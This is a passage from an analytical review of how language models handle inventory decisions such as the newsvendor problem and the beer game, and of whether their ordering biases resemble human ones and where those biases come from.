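The beer game uses one demand pattern and a few fixed costs, so a model might do well or badly for reasons specific to that game. Baek and colleagues' tests of stable and changing demand are part of InventoryBench, a broader set of 1,320 cases. In each case, a model manages one product for about 50 periods. Unsold stock carries over and unmet demand is lost.

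Of the cases, 720 use demand generated from ten types of pattern, including stable demand, sudden shifts, trends and seasons. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 H&M fashion products, with a description of each product and the calendar date. The cases combine three critical fractiles (0.50, 0.80 and 0.95) with three delivery conditions. The score is again profit as a share of the profit from meeting all demand with no leftovers, and any loss counts as zero.

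Working alone, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494, GPT-5 Mini 0.460 and Grok 4.1 Fast 0.459. The comparison rule, a base-stock policy with a cap on each order, scored 0.445. (Baek and colleagues also tested models together with the rule and with people.) These overall scores are similar, but there are large differences between delivery conditions. *SabreAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, gives the models' scores by condition. The table shows them for generated demand, with the rule's scores averaged from Baek and colleagues' detailed results.

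| Deliveries | Base-stock rule | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| After 4 periods | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| After 1 to 3 periods, with a quarter of orders lost | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

With immediate delivery, which leaves no supply line to track, all three models do slightly better than the rule. They all do worse than the rule when delivery takes four periods. The delay hurts most when leftovers are expensive, as these scores for stable demand and a four-period delay show.

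| Critical fractile | Base-stock rule | Gemini 3 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

The seller starts with no stock and cannot meet demand in the first four of the 50 periods, so even a perfect seller could score only about 0.92. At a critical fractile of 0.50, storing a unit for one period costs as much as selling a unit earns. Gemini's score of 0.02 therefore means its leftover stock was typically about as large as its sales, or larger. Baek and colleagues attribute such results to difficulty in tracking goods that have been ordered but not yet delivered. They did not estimate how much weight the models gave these goods, but repeatedly reordering them would produce this result.

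The rule performs badly when deliveries go missing, because it counts lost orders as still on their way and stops ordering. The models' higher scores here partly reflect good judgment. In one case, Gemini was given the rule's recommendation to order nothing, but it correctly identified three lost shipments and ordered 210 units. But a model that gave little weight to its supply line would also do well here, because it would keep ordering to cover the shortfall. The scores fit this explanation. Of the three models, GPT-5 Mini scored best when deliveries reliably took four periods and worst when orders were lost, while Grok did the reverse.

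The other two models shared Gemini's weak response to the margin. As the critical fractile rose from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods with leftovers rose by 8 percentage points for Grok and 4 for GPT-5 Mini, compared with 13 under the rule. GPT-4 made a similar mistake with wodgets, although Gemini, Grok and GPT-5 Mini also had to estimate demand and cope with delays. Gemini and Grok had leftovers in about three quarters of periods even at a fractile of 0.50, which helps explain why their scores improve so much when storage is cheap.

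The models followed real shifts in demand and also made good use of information that the rule ignores. For a swimwear product, one model predicted higher demand in March because spring was coming and treated November as the off-season. All three models scored higher than the rule on the H&M products with immediate delivery.

InventoryBench has no scores for people working without a computer's recommendation, so it cannot show whether the models beat people. *MerchantBench* compares models with people, but in a much broader task. Eight language models each ran a simulated online store for 365 days, dealing with suppliers, cash flow and delayed results from individual orders. The best set-up finished with 27.3% of the human participants' average net assets. Poor ordering may explain only a small part of that gap. A store can also fail through bad product choices or running out of cash, and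 a few very successful people could have raised the human average.

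## How closely do the models' decisions match human ones?

A claim that a language model orders like a person can mean three things. It can mean that the model's orders move in the same direction as people's when an experimenter changes something, such as the cost of a wodget. It can mean that the orders have the same distribution, so that simulated buyers choose 75, 150 or 225 as often as real ones do. Or it can mean that the model and people reach their orders by the same process, in which case practice or a new wording should affect both in the same way. Most claims of human-like behavior are based on the first kind of match, which is the easiest to achieve.

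### Eighteen biases in three wordings

*A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases. The paper appeared in a journal in 2025, but the models date from June 2023. Each test had a standard version from psychology, one about inventory and one about another operations setting, and each model answered every question 30 times. The models showed the usual human bias in almost half of the experiments.

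The table covers the inventory wordings most directly related to risk and stock. The human results come from the original psychology questions, so they are only a rough guide to how a buyer would answer.

| Choice | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two order quantities, one with a steadier profit | Usually prefer the steadier one | Unclear | Steadier one |
| A sure gain of $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000 | 80% take the sure gain | No clear preference | Sure gain |
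| A sure loss of $3,000 or an 80% chance of losing $4,000 | 8% take the sure loss | Sure loss | Sure loss |
| Sell 200 of 600 units for sure, or a one-in-three chance of selling all | 72% choose certainty when the question describes gains, 22% when it describes losses | Gamble either way | Certainty either way |
| Import a fruit with known or unknown odds of success | Usually prefer known odds | No pattern | Unknown odds |
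| Place a rush order, after a reminder of possible regret | The reminder changes the choice | Rush order regardless | Rush order regardless |
| Who is happier: a seller with one $50 gain, or one with a $100 gain and a $50 loss? | The first | Mostly no difference | The first |

The first item is a simplified newsvendor problem. The smaller order earns $5,500 if demand is high and $4,500 if it is low, while the larger one earns $9,000 or $1,000. Both average $5,000. In a second version, the larger order earns $9,500 when demand is high, so it averages $250 more, but GPT-4 still preferred the smaller one. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5 as a risk-taker here, but that description is doubtful because they find no significant difference between it and the cautious GPT-4 in the first version.

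This caution does not carry over to actual orders. In the test by Liu and colleagues, a cautious seller should order fewer than 75 low-margin wodgets, but GPT-4 ordered about 175. A model's choices in two-option questions seem to predict its order quantities poorly.

GPT-4's answers about gains, losses and framing also have a simpler explanation than human psychology, because a program that always chose the certain option would give the same answers. It would look human on gains and rational on losses, since the sure loss of $3,000 is smaller than the gamble's average loss of $3,200. But GPT-4 did not always choose the certain option. When the question was about expanding a factory, it preferred the gamble on gains.

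GPT-4's answer to the fruit question depended on the wording. An importer knows that mangosteen has a one-in-three chance of becoming popular, and that durian and rambutan share the other two thirds in unknown proportions. GPT-4 leaned toward the unknown odds. In the standard version, which has the same logic but uses colored balls in an urn, it leaned toward the known odds. Chen and colleagues emphasize that the models' answers were fairly consistent across wordings, but this stock decision is a clear exception.

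A model's bias can match the human one in direction but differ in size. In the standard regret question, a student who is late for a quiz may have left their car unlocked. After a reminder that the car could be burgled, 69% of people chose to go back and check it, compared with 35% after a reminder that they could miss the quiz. GPT-4 almost always chose to go back after the first reminder and never did after the second. The difference between the two reminders was 34 percentage points for people and nearly 100 for GPT-4.

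The 30 answers also come from one model given one prompt, so a small p-value shows that the model answers consistently, not that a varied population would have the same tendency.

### Better at sums, worse at judgment?

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a well-defined mathematical answer, but more biased on matters of preference. Anton Ovchinnikov, one of the researchers, makes a stronger claim about accuracy in Neuroscience News' *AI Thinks Like Us*: "When a decision has a clear right answer, AI nails it".

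On some questions, the models were correct more often than people. When asked how likely a positive medical test is to be right when the disease is rare, GPT-4 answered correctly every time in all three wordings, while only 11 of 60 participants at Harvard Medical School did so in the original study. On a set of three trick questions, people average 1.24 correct answers, while GPT-3.5 averaged 2.7 and GPT-4 got all three right.

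But GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on a logic puzzle that does have a correct answer. The puzzle asks which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, and GPT-4 usually made the human mistake of looking for confirmation. GPT-4 was also worse at producing random sequences. When the models had to choose at random each day whether to hold extra stock, GPT-4's choices had a correlation of −0.42 from one day to the next, compared with −0.18 for GPT-3.5. That means GPT-4, like people, alternated too much, switching on about 71% of days instead of the 50% expected from a fair coin.

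The newsvendor problem is another exception. Its exact answer takes one line of arithmetic, but GPT-4 was far off. Apparently, an exact answer helps only if the model treats the question as a calculation, and a request to "place an order" may not prompt it to do so.

### Nine experiments and an easy test

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026) tested models on whole experiments instead of short questions. It used nine well-known operations experiments that several universities had recently rerun with people, providing new human data. The 11 models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and none was a reasoning model. A model's result counted as a match only if it went in the same direction as the human result, with a p-value below 0.01.

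The paper's abstract says that the models reproduce most effects. If a match requires every hypothesis in an experiment to hold, the paper's results table shows matches in 54 of 99 combinations of model and experiment. The two largest Qwen models matched people in seven of the nine experiments, and the smallest LLaMA model in one.

The newsvendor experiment was among the easiest to pass. Nine of the 11 models passed by ordering significantly less than 225 of the high-margin product and significantly more than 75 of the low-margin one. A model that always ordered the same amount between 75 and 225 would also pass. The table gives average orders for six models that passed and for the students in the rerun by Davis and Flicker.

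| Who ordered | High-margin (best: 225) | Low-margin (best: 75) | Gap (best: 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Cornell | 196 | 131 | 65 |
| Students, UT Dallas | 178 | 135 | 43 |
| Qwen-72B | 175 | 150 | 26 |
| LLaMA-70B | 164 | 150 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 184 | 171 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 117 | 110 | 7 |
| Qwen-32B | 150 | 146 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 147 | 144 | 3 |

GPT-4o mini passed even though it ordered well below mean demand for a product whose optimal order is well above it. GPT-3.5 ordered nearly the same amount of each product. Only Qwen-72B came close to the human pattern, responding to cost about 60% as strongly as the Dallas students did. GPT-4's average orders were close to the 182 and 175 that Liu and colleagues reported, so two separate studies have now found that it responds weakly to cost.

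### Forecasts that hardly move

The forecasting experiment has the same weakness. Participants see past demand and predict next week's. Some changes in demand are temporary noise and others are permanent shifts in its level, and a good forecaster should react only to the permanent ones. A participant's reaction is the share of the last forecast error that they add to their next forecast. If the forecast was 100 and demand was 110, someone with a reaction of 0.59 now forecasts about 106.

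The best reaction depends on W, the variance of the permanent changes divided by the variance of the noise:

best reaction = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)).

The best reaction was 0 in the stable condition, which had no permanent changes, and 0.94 in the unstable condition, where W was 16.

| Who forecast | Stable demand (best: 0) | Unstable demand (best: 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
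| LLaMA-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |

People overreact when demand is stable and underreact slightly when it is unstable. All 11 models reproduced this pattern, but so would anyone who reacted with the same strength regardless of how stable demand was, as long as that strength was between 0 and 0.94.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao write that the models seem more rational than people on average. That is true of the left column, where the four models overreact less to noise than people do. But the models also respond less to real changes, so they do much worse than people in the right column. After a permanent jump of 40 units, a person would raise the forecast by about 36, close to the ideal 38, while GPT-4 would raise it by 13.

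GPT-4's mild reaction to noise also contrasts with the heavy demand chasing that Liu and colleagues report. The forecasting prompt showed 30 weeks of demand, while theirs showed a single round. This fits the idea that models chase demand less when they see a longer history, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

### When payment comes first

The payment experiment is a better test of human-like bias because a model that always ordered the same amount would fail it. A shopkeeper orders widgets that cost $1 and sell for $2, and leftovers are worthless. Demand is the total of three dice, so it averages 10.5, which is also the best order if quantities are treated as continuous.

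Under own financing, the shopkeeper pays $1 for each widget when ordering and receives $2 for each sale. Under customer financing, the shopkeeper receives the $1 margin on every widget at the time of ordering and later pays back $2 for each one left over. The profit is the same either way:

own financing: −order + 2 × sales

customer financing: order − 2 × (order − sales) = −order + 2 × sales.

People nevertheless order more than 10.5 under own financing and less than 10.5 under customer financing. The usual explanation is mental accounting, in which people track payments made at different times separately. Someone who gives less weight to money that changes hands at the time of ordering will underrate the cost under own financing and the income under customer financing.

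Seven of the 11 models ordered significantly more under own financing. GPT-4 came closest to people, averaging 11.4 under own financing and 9.9 under the other scheme, one above 10.5 and one below. Qwen-72B also ordered more under own financing, as people do, but it ordered too little under both schemes, averaging 10.0 and 9.1.

This is real sensitivity to an irrelevant detail, and it runs in the same direction as in humans, but it may not be mental accounting. A model could also mistake the $2 sale price for the profit lost on each shortage, and the $2 refund for the full cost of each leftover. It would then use critical fractiles of 2/3 and 1/3, and order 12 and 9 widgets, respectively. A person who gave any payment at the time of ordering only two thirds of its proper weight would place the same orders, so average orders cannot distinguish mental accounting from a calculation error.

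### Shared information in the beer game

Croson and Donohue found that the bullwhip effect weakened when players could see every stage's stock. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao repeated the comparison with 11 simulated teams in each condition, and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the benefit. (An appendix also gives a passing p-value for LLaMA-70B, but this conflicts with the main results table and with the model's results for each stage.)

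A model could fail this test and still resemble people. In the replication with students, the benefit was statistically significant at only one of the two universities, and the models had to meet a stricter threshold with far fewer teams.

A small sample does not explain the results for several models, though. With GPT-4, sharing information made the retailer's and wholesaler's orders steadier but the distributor's and factory's more erratic (one-sided p-values of 0.97 and 1.00, where values near 1 point to the opposite effect). LLaMA-8B's orders became more erratic at every stage. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model than GPT-4, ordered more steadily at all four.

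### The spread of decisions

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao compared whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance one set of orders would have to move to become the other, using the pairing that requires the least movement. If the sets are the same size, you sort both, pair them in order and average the absolute differences. Here is a small invented example.

| Who ordered | Orders | Average | Distance from the people |
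|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 100, 150, 200, 250 | 175 | 0 |
| Model A | 175, 175, 175, 175 | 175 | 50 |
| Model B | 110, 160, 210, 260 | 185 | 10 |

Model A's average order exactly matches the human average, but its orders don't resemble any individual person's. Each of Model B's orders is close to one that a person placed, although its average differs from the human average.

The real models were more like Model A. In the newsvendor experiment, people's orders covered a wide range with few gaps, while the models' orders bunched on a few values. For the high-margin product, the distance from the human orders was 28 units for LLaMA-8B, 35 for LLaMA-70B, 40 for Qwen-72B, 59 for DeepSeek-V3 and 108 for LLaMA-3B. Human samples also differ from each other. The Cornell and Dallas students' average orders differed by 18 units, so the distance between the two groups was at least that large.

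GPT-4's distance of 85 looks wrong. Its average order was 184, close to the human average. If its orders clustered around 184, a distance of 85 would mean that people's orders were 85 units from 184 on average. Even orders spread evenly between 1 and 300 would average only about 79 units away.

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao calculate that, for LLaMA-70B, differences in spread account for more than 70% of the distance in this experiment. The average matters more than this suggests, because LLaMA-70B's average order was about 23 units below that of the two student samples combined, which is two thirds of its distance of 35. The gaps in average and in spread overlap, so they can't be treated as shares of a total.

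Making the models' decisions more random brought them closer to human ones. With Qwen-32B, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 and tuning the sampling cut the high-margin distance from 45 to 32. But very high temperatures produced many unusable answers.

People's orders are spread out partly because people differ from one another, as Lau, Hasija and Bearden found. Forty noisy copies of the same model could produce the same overall distribution even if every copy behaves alike on average. A better check would compare the variation in orders between participants with each participant's variation from round to round. Giving each copy a personal background does not easily fix this, since the agents in the study by Feng and colleagues had real people's backgrounds and still clustered near the optimum.

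### Is the same process at work?

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao also investigated why the models' decisions vary too little. They used a model to score LLaMA-70B's written reasoning for "freezing", which means using uncertainty about the future to justify repeating the same decision. Runs with more of this reasoning tended to be further from human behavior. They conclude that people err by adjusting too erratically, while models err by being too consistent.

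In the newsvendor problem, however, Schweitzer and Cachon's students repeated their previous order in 64% of rounds. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 almost never repeated an order after a large miss.

A queueing experiment gives clearer evidence that similar-looking behavior can have different sources. Customers see how long the wait is, then decide whether to buy a product of unknown quality. If some customers know the quality, a short wait suggests that they didn't buy because the quality is low, and a long wait suggests that it is high. People respond to both signals, but no model reproduced this full pattern. The three GPT models responded only to the negative signal from short waits, while DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen models responded only to the positive signal from long ones.

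### Using models in place of human subjects

Models seem to match human results somewhat better in psychology than in operations. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects across dozens of psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of interactions. In an interaction, the size of one effect depends on another factor, as when shared information helps a factory more than a retailer.

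For ordering decisions, simulated subjects are useful for catching confusing instructions or trying out a design before paying people to take part, but they are a poor basis for estimating the size of a bias. A positive result is also weak evidence if a model could produce it by giving the same answer every time, so the design should require the model to change its decision between conditions, as the payment experiment does.

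The missing spread matters most when someone uses simulated buyers to plan a real system. Suppose a supplier serves ten retailers whose orders are independent and average 175 units each, with a standard deviation of 50. Their total order has a standard deviation of about 158 units, and the supplier needs spare stock to cover that variation. If ten simulated retailers always ordered 175, the spare stock would look unnecessary.

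When Zhang, Zhang and Zhao asked LLaMA-70B to explain its reasoning before answering, its average decision often moved closer to people's, but the spread of its decisions came little closer to theirs. In the newsvendor experiment, the effect depended on the temperature. A model trained to reason may go further and calculate the best order, which would improve its decisions but make them less like a person's, unless the prompt can get it to make human mistakes on purpose.

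## Are the errors inherited from human text?

No published study has traced an ordering error in a language model to the human text it learned from. Models could plausibly pick up these errors from that text, and Liu and colleagues base their hypotheses on this idea, but several other causes could produce similar orders.

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. This produces a base model. In fine-tuning, developers train the base model on example instructions and answers (instruction tuning), and often on people's ratings of its answers (preference tuning). The table lists six possible causes of ordering errors and the pattern of orders each should produce in the newsvendor problem.

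| Possible cause | How it would work | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Habits of speech | Text about stock decisions often recommends a balance between surplus and shortage | Orders near the middle that change with the wording |
| Preference tuning | People who rate answers favor cautious advice | Cautious orders, but only after tuning |
| Attention mechanism | The network gives too much weight to some numbers in the prompt | Orders close to those numbers |
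| Failed arithmetic | The model uses the wrong critical fractile or multiplies wrongly | Orders piled up on specific wrong answers |
| Recall | The training text contains the published experiment | Published human or optimal orders, but only with the original details |
| Randomness | Better orders are more likely, but not certain | Widely spread orders whose average lies between the optimum and the center |

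Habits of speech, preference tuning and recall all depend on human material, but the other three could affect a machine that had never processed text. The two programs that Jiang and colleagues trained by trial and error in a simulation also underweighted the supply line, so at least one ordering error can arise without human text.

### What randomness can and cannot explain

Randomness can produce the pull-to-center effect without any help from the other causes. Su (2008), in *Bounded Rationality in Newsvendor Models*, assumes that people don't always choose the best order but choose better orders more often. In the standard version of this idea, called logit choice,

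probability of ordering q is proportional to exp(expected profit from q / β).

Here β measures how random the seller's orders are. When β is close to zero, the seller nearly always picks the best order, and when it is very large, every order is about equally likely.

With uniform demand from 0 to 300 and a cost of 3 francs, expected profit is 9q − 0.02q², which is the same as 1,012.5 − 0.02(q − 225)². The constant raises every order's profit equally, so it has no effect on the relative probabilities. That leaves

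probability of ordering q is proportional to exp(−0.02(q − 225)² / β).

This is a bell curve centered on the best order, 225, with a standard deviation of σ = 5√β. But a seller can only order between 0 and 300 units, so an order can be up to 225 units too low but only 75 too high. The cut-off therefore removes more of the high orders, and the average falls below 225. For the low-margin product, it removes more of the low orders, and the average rises above 75.

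| σ of the full bell curve | Average order (best: 225) | Average order (best: 75) | Standard deviation of actual orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 218 | 82 | 44 |
| 100 | 190 | 110 | 70 |
| 130 | 177 | 123 | 77 |
| 300 | 156 | 144 | 85 |
| No limit | 150 | 150 | 87 |

With σ set to 130, the predicted average order is 177 for the high-margin product, which matches the students' average, and 123 for the low-margin product, where the students averaged 134. The fit is decent but not exact, and it requires a lot of randomness. At this σ, an order that earns 676 francs less than the best one is still 37% as likely to be chosen, even though the best order earns only 1,012.5 francs.

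Most language models don't order that erratically. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, their newsvendor orders bunched on a few values.

Randomness also can't push the average order past the center, 150. For the low-margin product, an order of 120 earns more than an order of 180 because it is closer to the optimum of 75, so the seller must choose 120 more often. The same is true of every pair of orders equally far above and below 150, so the average has to stay under 150. This argument holds for any formula that makes better orders more likely.

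GPT-4's orders for this product averaged about 175, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if it had picked 150 orders at random, their average would have a standard error of about 7 units, and 175 would be more than three standard errors too high. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* found nearly the same average, 171, in a separate test.

A language model chooses its words by a formula like Su's, with the network's score for each word in place of expected profit and the temperature in place of β, but those scores don't necessarily rise with profit. At a temperature near zero, the randomness in the model's choices almost disappears, so any error that remains must have another cause. Feng and colleagues found that changing the temperature had little effect on orders.

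### "Balance", caution and the numbers in the prompt

The main evidence for inherited habits of speech is how often the models wrote about "balance" in the test by Liu and colleagues, who propose that patterns in the training text act as strong prior expectations that the model relies on when it is uncertain. But the models may have used the word because of the prompt, one version of which asks the model to "weigh the trade-off between overordering (leftover) and underordering (shortage)". A tendency to favor balance also doesn't explain why GPT-4 ordered about 25 units more than the middle of the range.

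Some indirect evidence supports preference tuning as an explanation. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave classic psychology questions to twelve models from four families. Six questions concerned preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of them, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three and the older Claude 2 to one. Ten other questions concerned beliefs and had correct answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

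As models improved, their preferences became more human-like and their beliefs more accurate. Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference tuning partly explains the change in preferences. They didn't test this, and the models they compared differ in much more than their tuning.

The newsvendor problem looks more like a belief question, because the goal given in the prompt is to maximize profit and only one order quantity does that. Caution also can't explain why GPT-4 ordered far too much of the low-margin product.

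The attention mechanism determines how much each earlier word affects the next one. Liu and colleagues argue that it gives too much weight to early or recent inputs, which makes models anchor on the early ones and chase the recent ones. This explanation is hard to disprove because it allows for both errors, but their own data provide two partial tests.

The prompt for uniform demand gave the ends of the range, 1 and 300, and left the model to work out the mean, while the prompt for normal demand stated the mean of 150.5. If GPT-4 had been drawn to the stated mean, its orders should have been closer to 150 under normal demand, but they changed by no more than 2 units. GPT-4o's orders moved toward 150 by about 6 and 11 units, but the best orders also moved that way, so GPT-4o may have been responding to the change in demand.

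The other test is whether the model overweights recent inputs. From round 2 on, the prompt also gave the latest demand, which averages about 150, so overweighting it would move the model's orders toward 150 over the game. GPT-4's low-margin orders drifted slightly further away from 150. The attention mechanism may well contribute to demand chasing, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4 ordered so much.

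### Failed arithmetic

Liu and colleagues show one calculation in which LLaMA-8B made two errors. For a high-margin product, it used the low-margin product's critical fractile of 0.25, and it multiplied this by mean demand to get 150.5 × 0.25 = 37.625. The correct calculation is roughly 300 × 0.75 = 225.

A single slip can have large effects. The critical fractile here is the profit margin divided by the price. Someone who divides the cost by the price instead will order 75 where 225 is best, and 225 where 75 is best. If a model makes this mistake in a share s of its decisions and is otherwise correct, its average orders are

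high-margin product: 225 − 150s

low-margin product: 75 + 150s.

When s is 0.32, the averages are 177 and 123, the same as Su's randomness produces with a σ of 130. When s is above one half, both averages pass the center, which randomness can't cause.

To match GPT-4's averages, s would have to be about 0.28 for the high-margin product and 0.67 for the low-margin one. That would mean GPT-4 tended to give the larger answer for both products. One of its explanations is consistent with this, giving the formula's answer as 225 in a run that Liu and colleagues describe as low-margin. The individual orders would be much better evidence. If this slip were the main cause, they would cluster near 75 and 225, with few around the average.

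### Does the architecture prevent correct orders?

Liu and colleagues found that errors persisted even when the prompt contained the formula for the best order. They conclude that the errors "stem from architectural constraints rather than knowledge gaps".

GPT-4o's orders were almost exact when the prompt included the formula. Only the prompt had changed, so the model's architecture can't have caused its earlier errors.

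The errors that GPT-4 and LLaMA-8B still made don't establish an architectural cause either, because the three models differ in size, training text and fine-tuning as well as in architecture (the layout of the network). OpenAI hasn't published the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so the claim that GPT-4o has an "efficiency-optimized architecture" that favors direct calculation is a guess based on its orders.

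To test whether risk causes the errors, Liu and colleagues ruled out losses by raising demand to 901–1,200 units, as Schweitzer and Cachon had done. But they also supplied the formula, so any difference from the original test could come from the higher demand, the formula or both. A fair comparison would use their test with the formula and the original demand, or repeat the high-demand test without the formula.

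The high-demand setting eliminates losses but not financial risk, although they call it "risk-neutral" and write that it eliminates financial risk. Someone who orders 975 units at 9 francs each earns 2,037 francs if demand is 901 and 2,925 if it is 975 or more, so profit is uncertain and a risk-averse seller would still have a reason to order less. This undermines one of their proposed causes, "semantic interference", in which ordinary associations of words override the mathematics, because the evidence for it is that GPT-4 wrote about managing risk where there was supposedly none.

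The "paradox of intelligence" disappears if the later GPT-4o is the more capable model. LLaMA-8B also doesn't fit the claim that sophisticated reasoning makes orders worse. It is by far the simplest of the three models but still made large errors, which Liu and colleagues attribute to too little computing capacity. If both too much and too little sophistication can cause errors, the theory is consistent with almost any ranking of the models.

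In simpler anchoring tests, more capable models do better. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 100 questions, such as how much a pelican weighs, after showing them a high or low number. The smallest Qwen model showed clear anchoring on 61% of questions, GPT-4o mini on 37% and GPT-4o on 27%. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, had the lowest rates, at 25% and 22%, only slightly below GPT-4o's.

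### Do biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning?

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* uses instruction-tuned models because tuning on human instructions, feedback and preferences "may make them better suited" to imitating human judgment. The study ran no base models, so its results can't show whether tuning made any difference.

The best causal evidence comes from Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky's *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They took two base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other model's. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds and scored the models on 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they compared a manager's answers to "Which allocation level do you choose" with and without an earlier question that mentioned 74%.

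If the instruction data cause the biases, models that share instruction data should have similar bias scores. If pretraining causes them, models with the same base should be more alike. Itzhak and colleagues tested this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for two clearly separate groups and near 0 for groups that overlap completely. It was 0.104 when they grouped models by base, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random.

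Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of instruction data. But even 0.104 is a low score, so models with different bases still had broadly similar biases.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more biased. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, both base models scored close to zero. After their original fine-tuning, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32, which is a bias in the opposite direction. When the models were fine-tuned on each other's data, most kept the direction of their base. Itzhak and colleagues take this to mean that pretraining creates a hidden bias that fine-tuning brings out. But the results would look much the same if fine-tuning created the bias and the base only determined its direction.

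OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text, so the effect of "pretraining" can't be attributed to the text alone. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which are closer in size and design. This result makes architecture a less likely explanation, but it doesn't identify which parts of the text matter.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared base and tuned models. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine answers and added a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on a low or high number. The table shows how far the added sentence moved the model's expected answer, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest options.

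| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −11% | +13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | −14% | +20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −4% | +4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | −6% | +2% |

Both base models anchor, so tuning isn't necessary for the effect. Tuning strengthened anchoring in Qwen and had mixed results in Llama. The effect was about three times as large in base Qwen as in base Llama. Both are transformers, the attention-based design that nearly all current language models share, so having an attention mechanism doesn't determine how strongly a model anchors.

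Owusu and colleagues then estimated which connections inside each network carry the effect. They kept the top 5% of connections for each model, and the base and tuned versions shared about two thirds of them. But the shared connections weren't always enough to reproduce the effect. In the base Qwen model, the base version's top connections accounted for 92% of a low number's effect, while the tuned version's accounted for only 29%. Tuning seems to change how the network produces the bias, even when the behavior looks similar.

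The layers where the anchor has its effect also vary by model. Huang and colleagues traced ten questions through a tuned Llama model and found that the anchor acted mainly in the early layers. Owusu and colleagues also found early effects in Llama, but in Qwen the effects were strongest in the middle and later layers.

None of these studies used an ordering task, and it isn't clear that their results carry over to one, because a network could handle the two kinds of number involved in completely different ways. A slot machine's number is irrelevant to the question and should be ignored, whereas mean demand is useful to a newsvendor, who errs by adjusting from it by the wrong amount.

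### Could the models have recalled the experiment?

Liu and colleagues kept the wodgets, francs and prices from Schweitzer and Cachon's 2000 paper. When they supplied the formula, they also told the models, "You have previously learned about the newsvendor problem", which was true of the second group of students in the 2000 paper. Any model trained on that paper, or on one of the many later papers that describe it, could have linked these details to published results.

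A model could order better by recalling the best orders from the literature, or worse by recalling the human averages, so recall could make it look either rational or biased. GPT-4's low-margin average of 175 matches neither the best order of 75 nor the human average of 134, so simple recall of either number doesn't explain it.

GPT-4o's almost exact orders seem to come from calculation, although recall is more plausible here because Schweitzer and Cachon had already published the answers for uniform demand, including demand of 901 to 1,200. GPT-4o was just as accurate with normal demand over that higher range, which their original experiment did not include. Feng and colleagues' models also stayed near the optimum while prices and costs changed every round.

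The same concern applies to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, which adapted its prompts from the experiments' original instructions. The direction of each effect had been published years earlier, so a model could match people because it had learned about the result, without having the bias.

Studies of anchoring have started to deal with this. Huang and colleagues wrote new questions and checked that the models did not already know the answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) tested six open models with alternative questions and anchors and still found mostly positive anchoring effects, though their size varied a lot between models.

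A suitable version of the newsvendor problem with a different story already exists. *Pull-to-center is not just for newsvendors* (2022) recast the problem as a mathematically identical game about price gouging, and people showed the equivalent pattern. The human error therefore doesn't depend on framing the problem as an inventory decision.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

OLMo would be a good model to start with, because its pretraining text is public and researchers can compare its base and tuned versions. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so they could use Owusu and colleagues' method of giving the model a fixed set of answers and measuring the probability of each. This would also show the full distribution of orders, including any clustering at 75 or 225.

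Each model would place only first-round orders, at five or more critical fractiles between 0.1 and 0.9, so that feedback could not affect the results. Researchers could then measure how strongly orders respond to the margin separately from how high they are overall. After that, they would change one factor at a time.

| Change | Likely cause if the error shrinks |
|---|---|
| New product, currency and numbers, with the same critical fractiles | Recall |
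| The price gouging story, also with new numbers | Habits of speech about stock |
| No request to weigh ordering too much against too little | The wording of the prompt |
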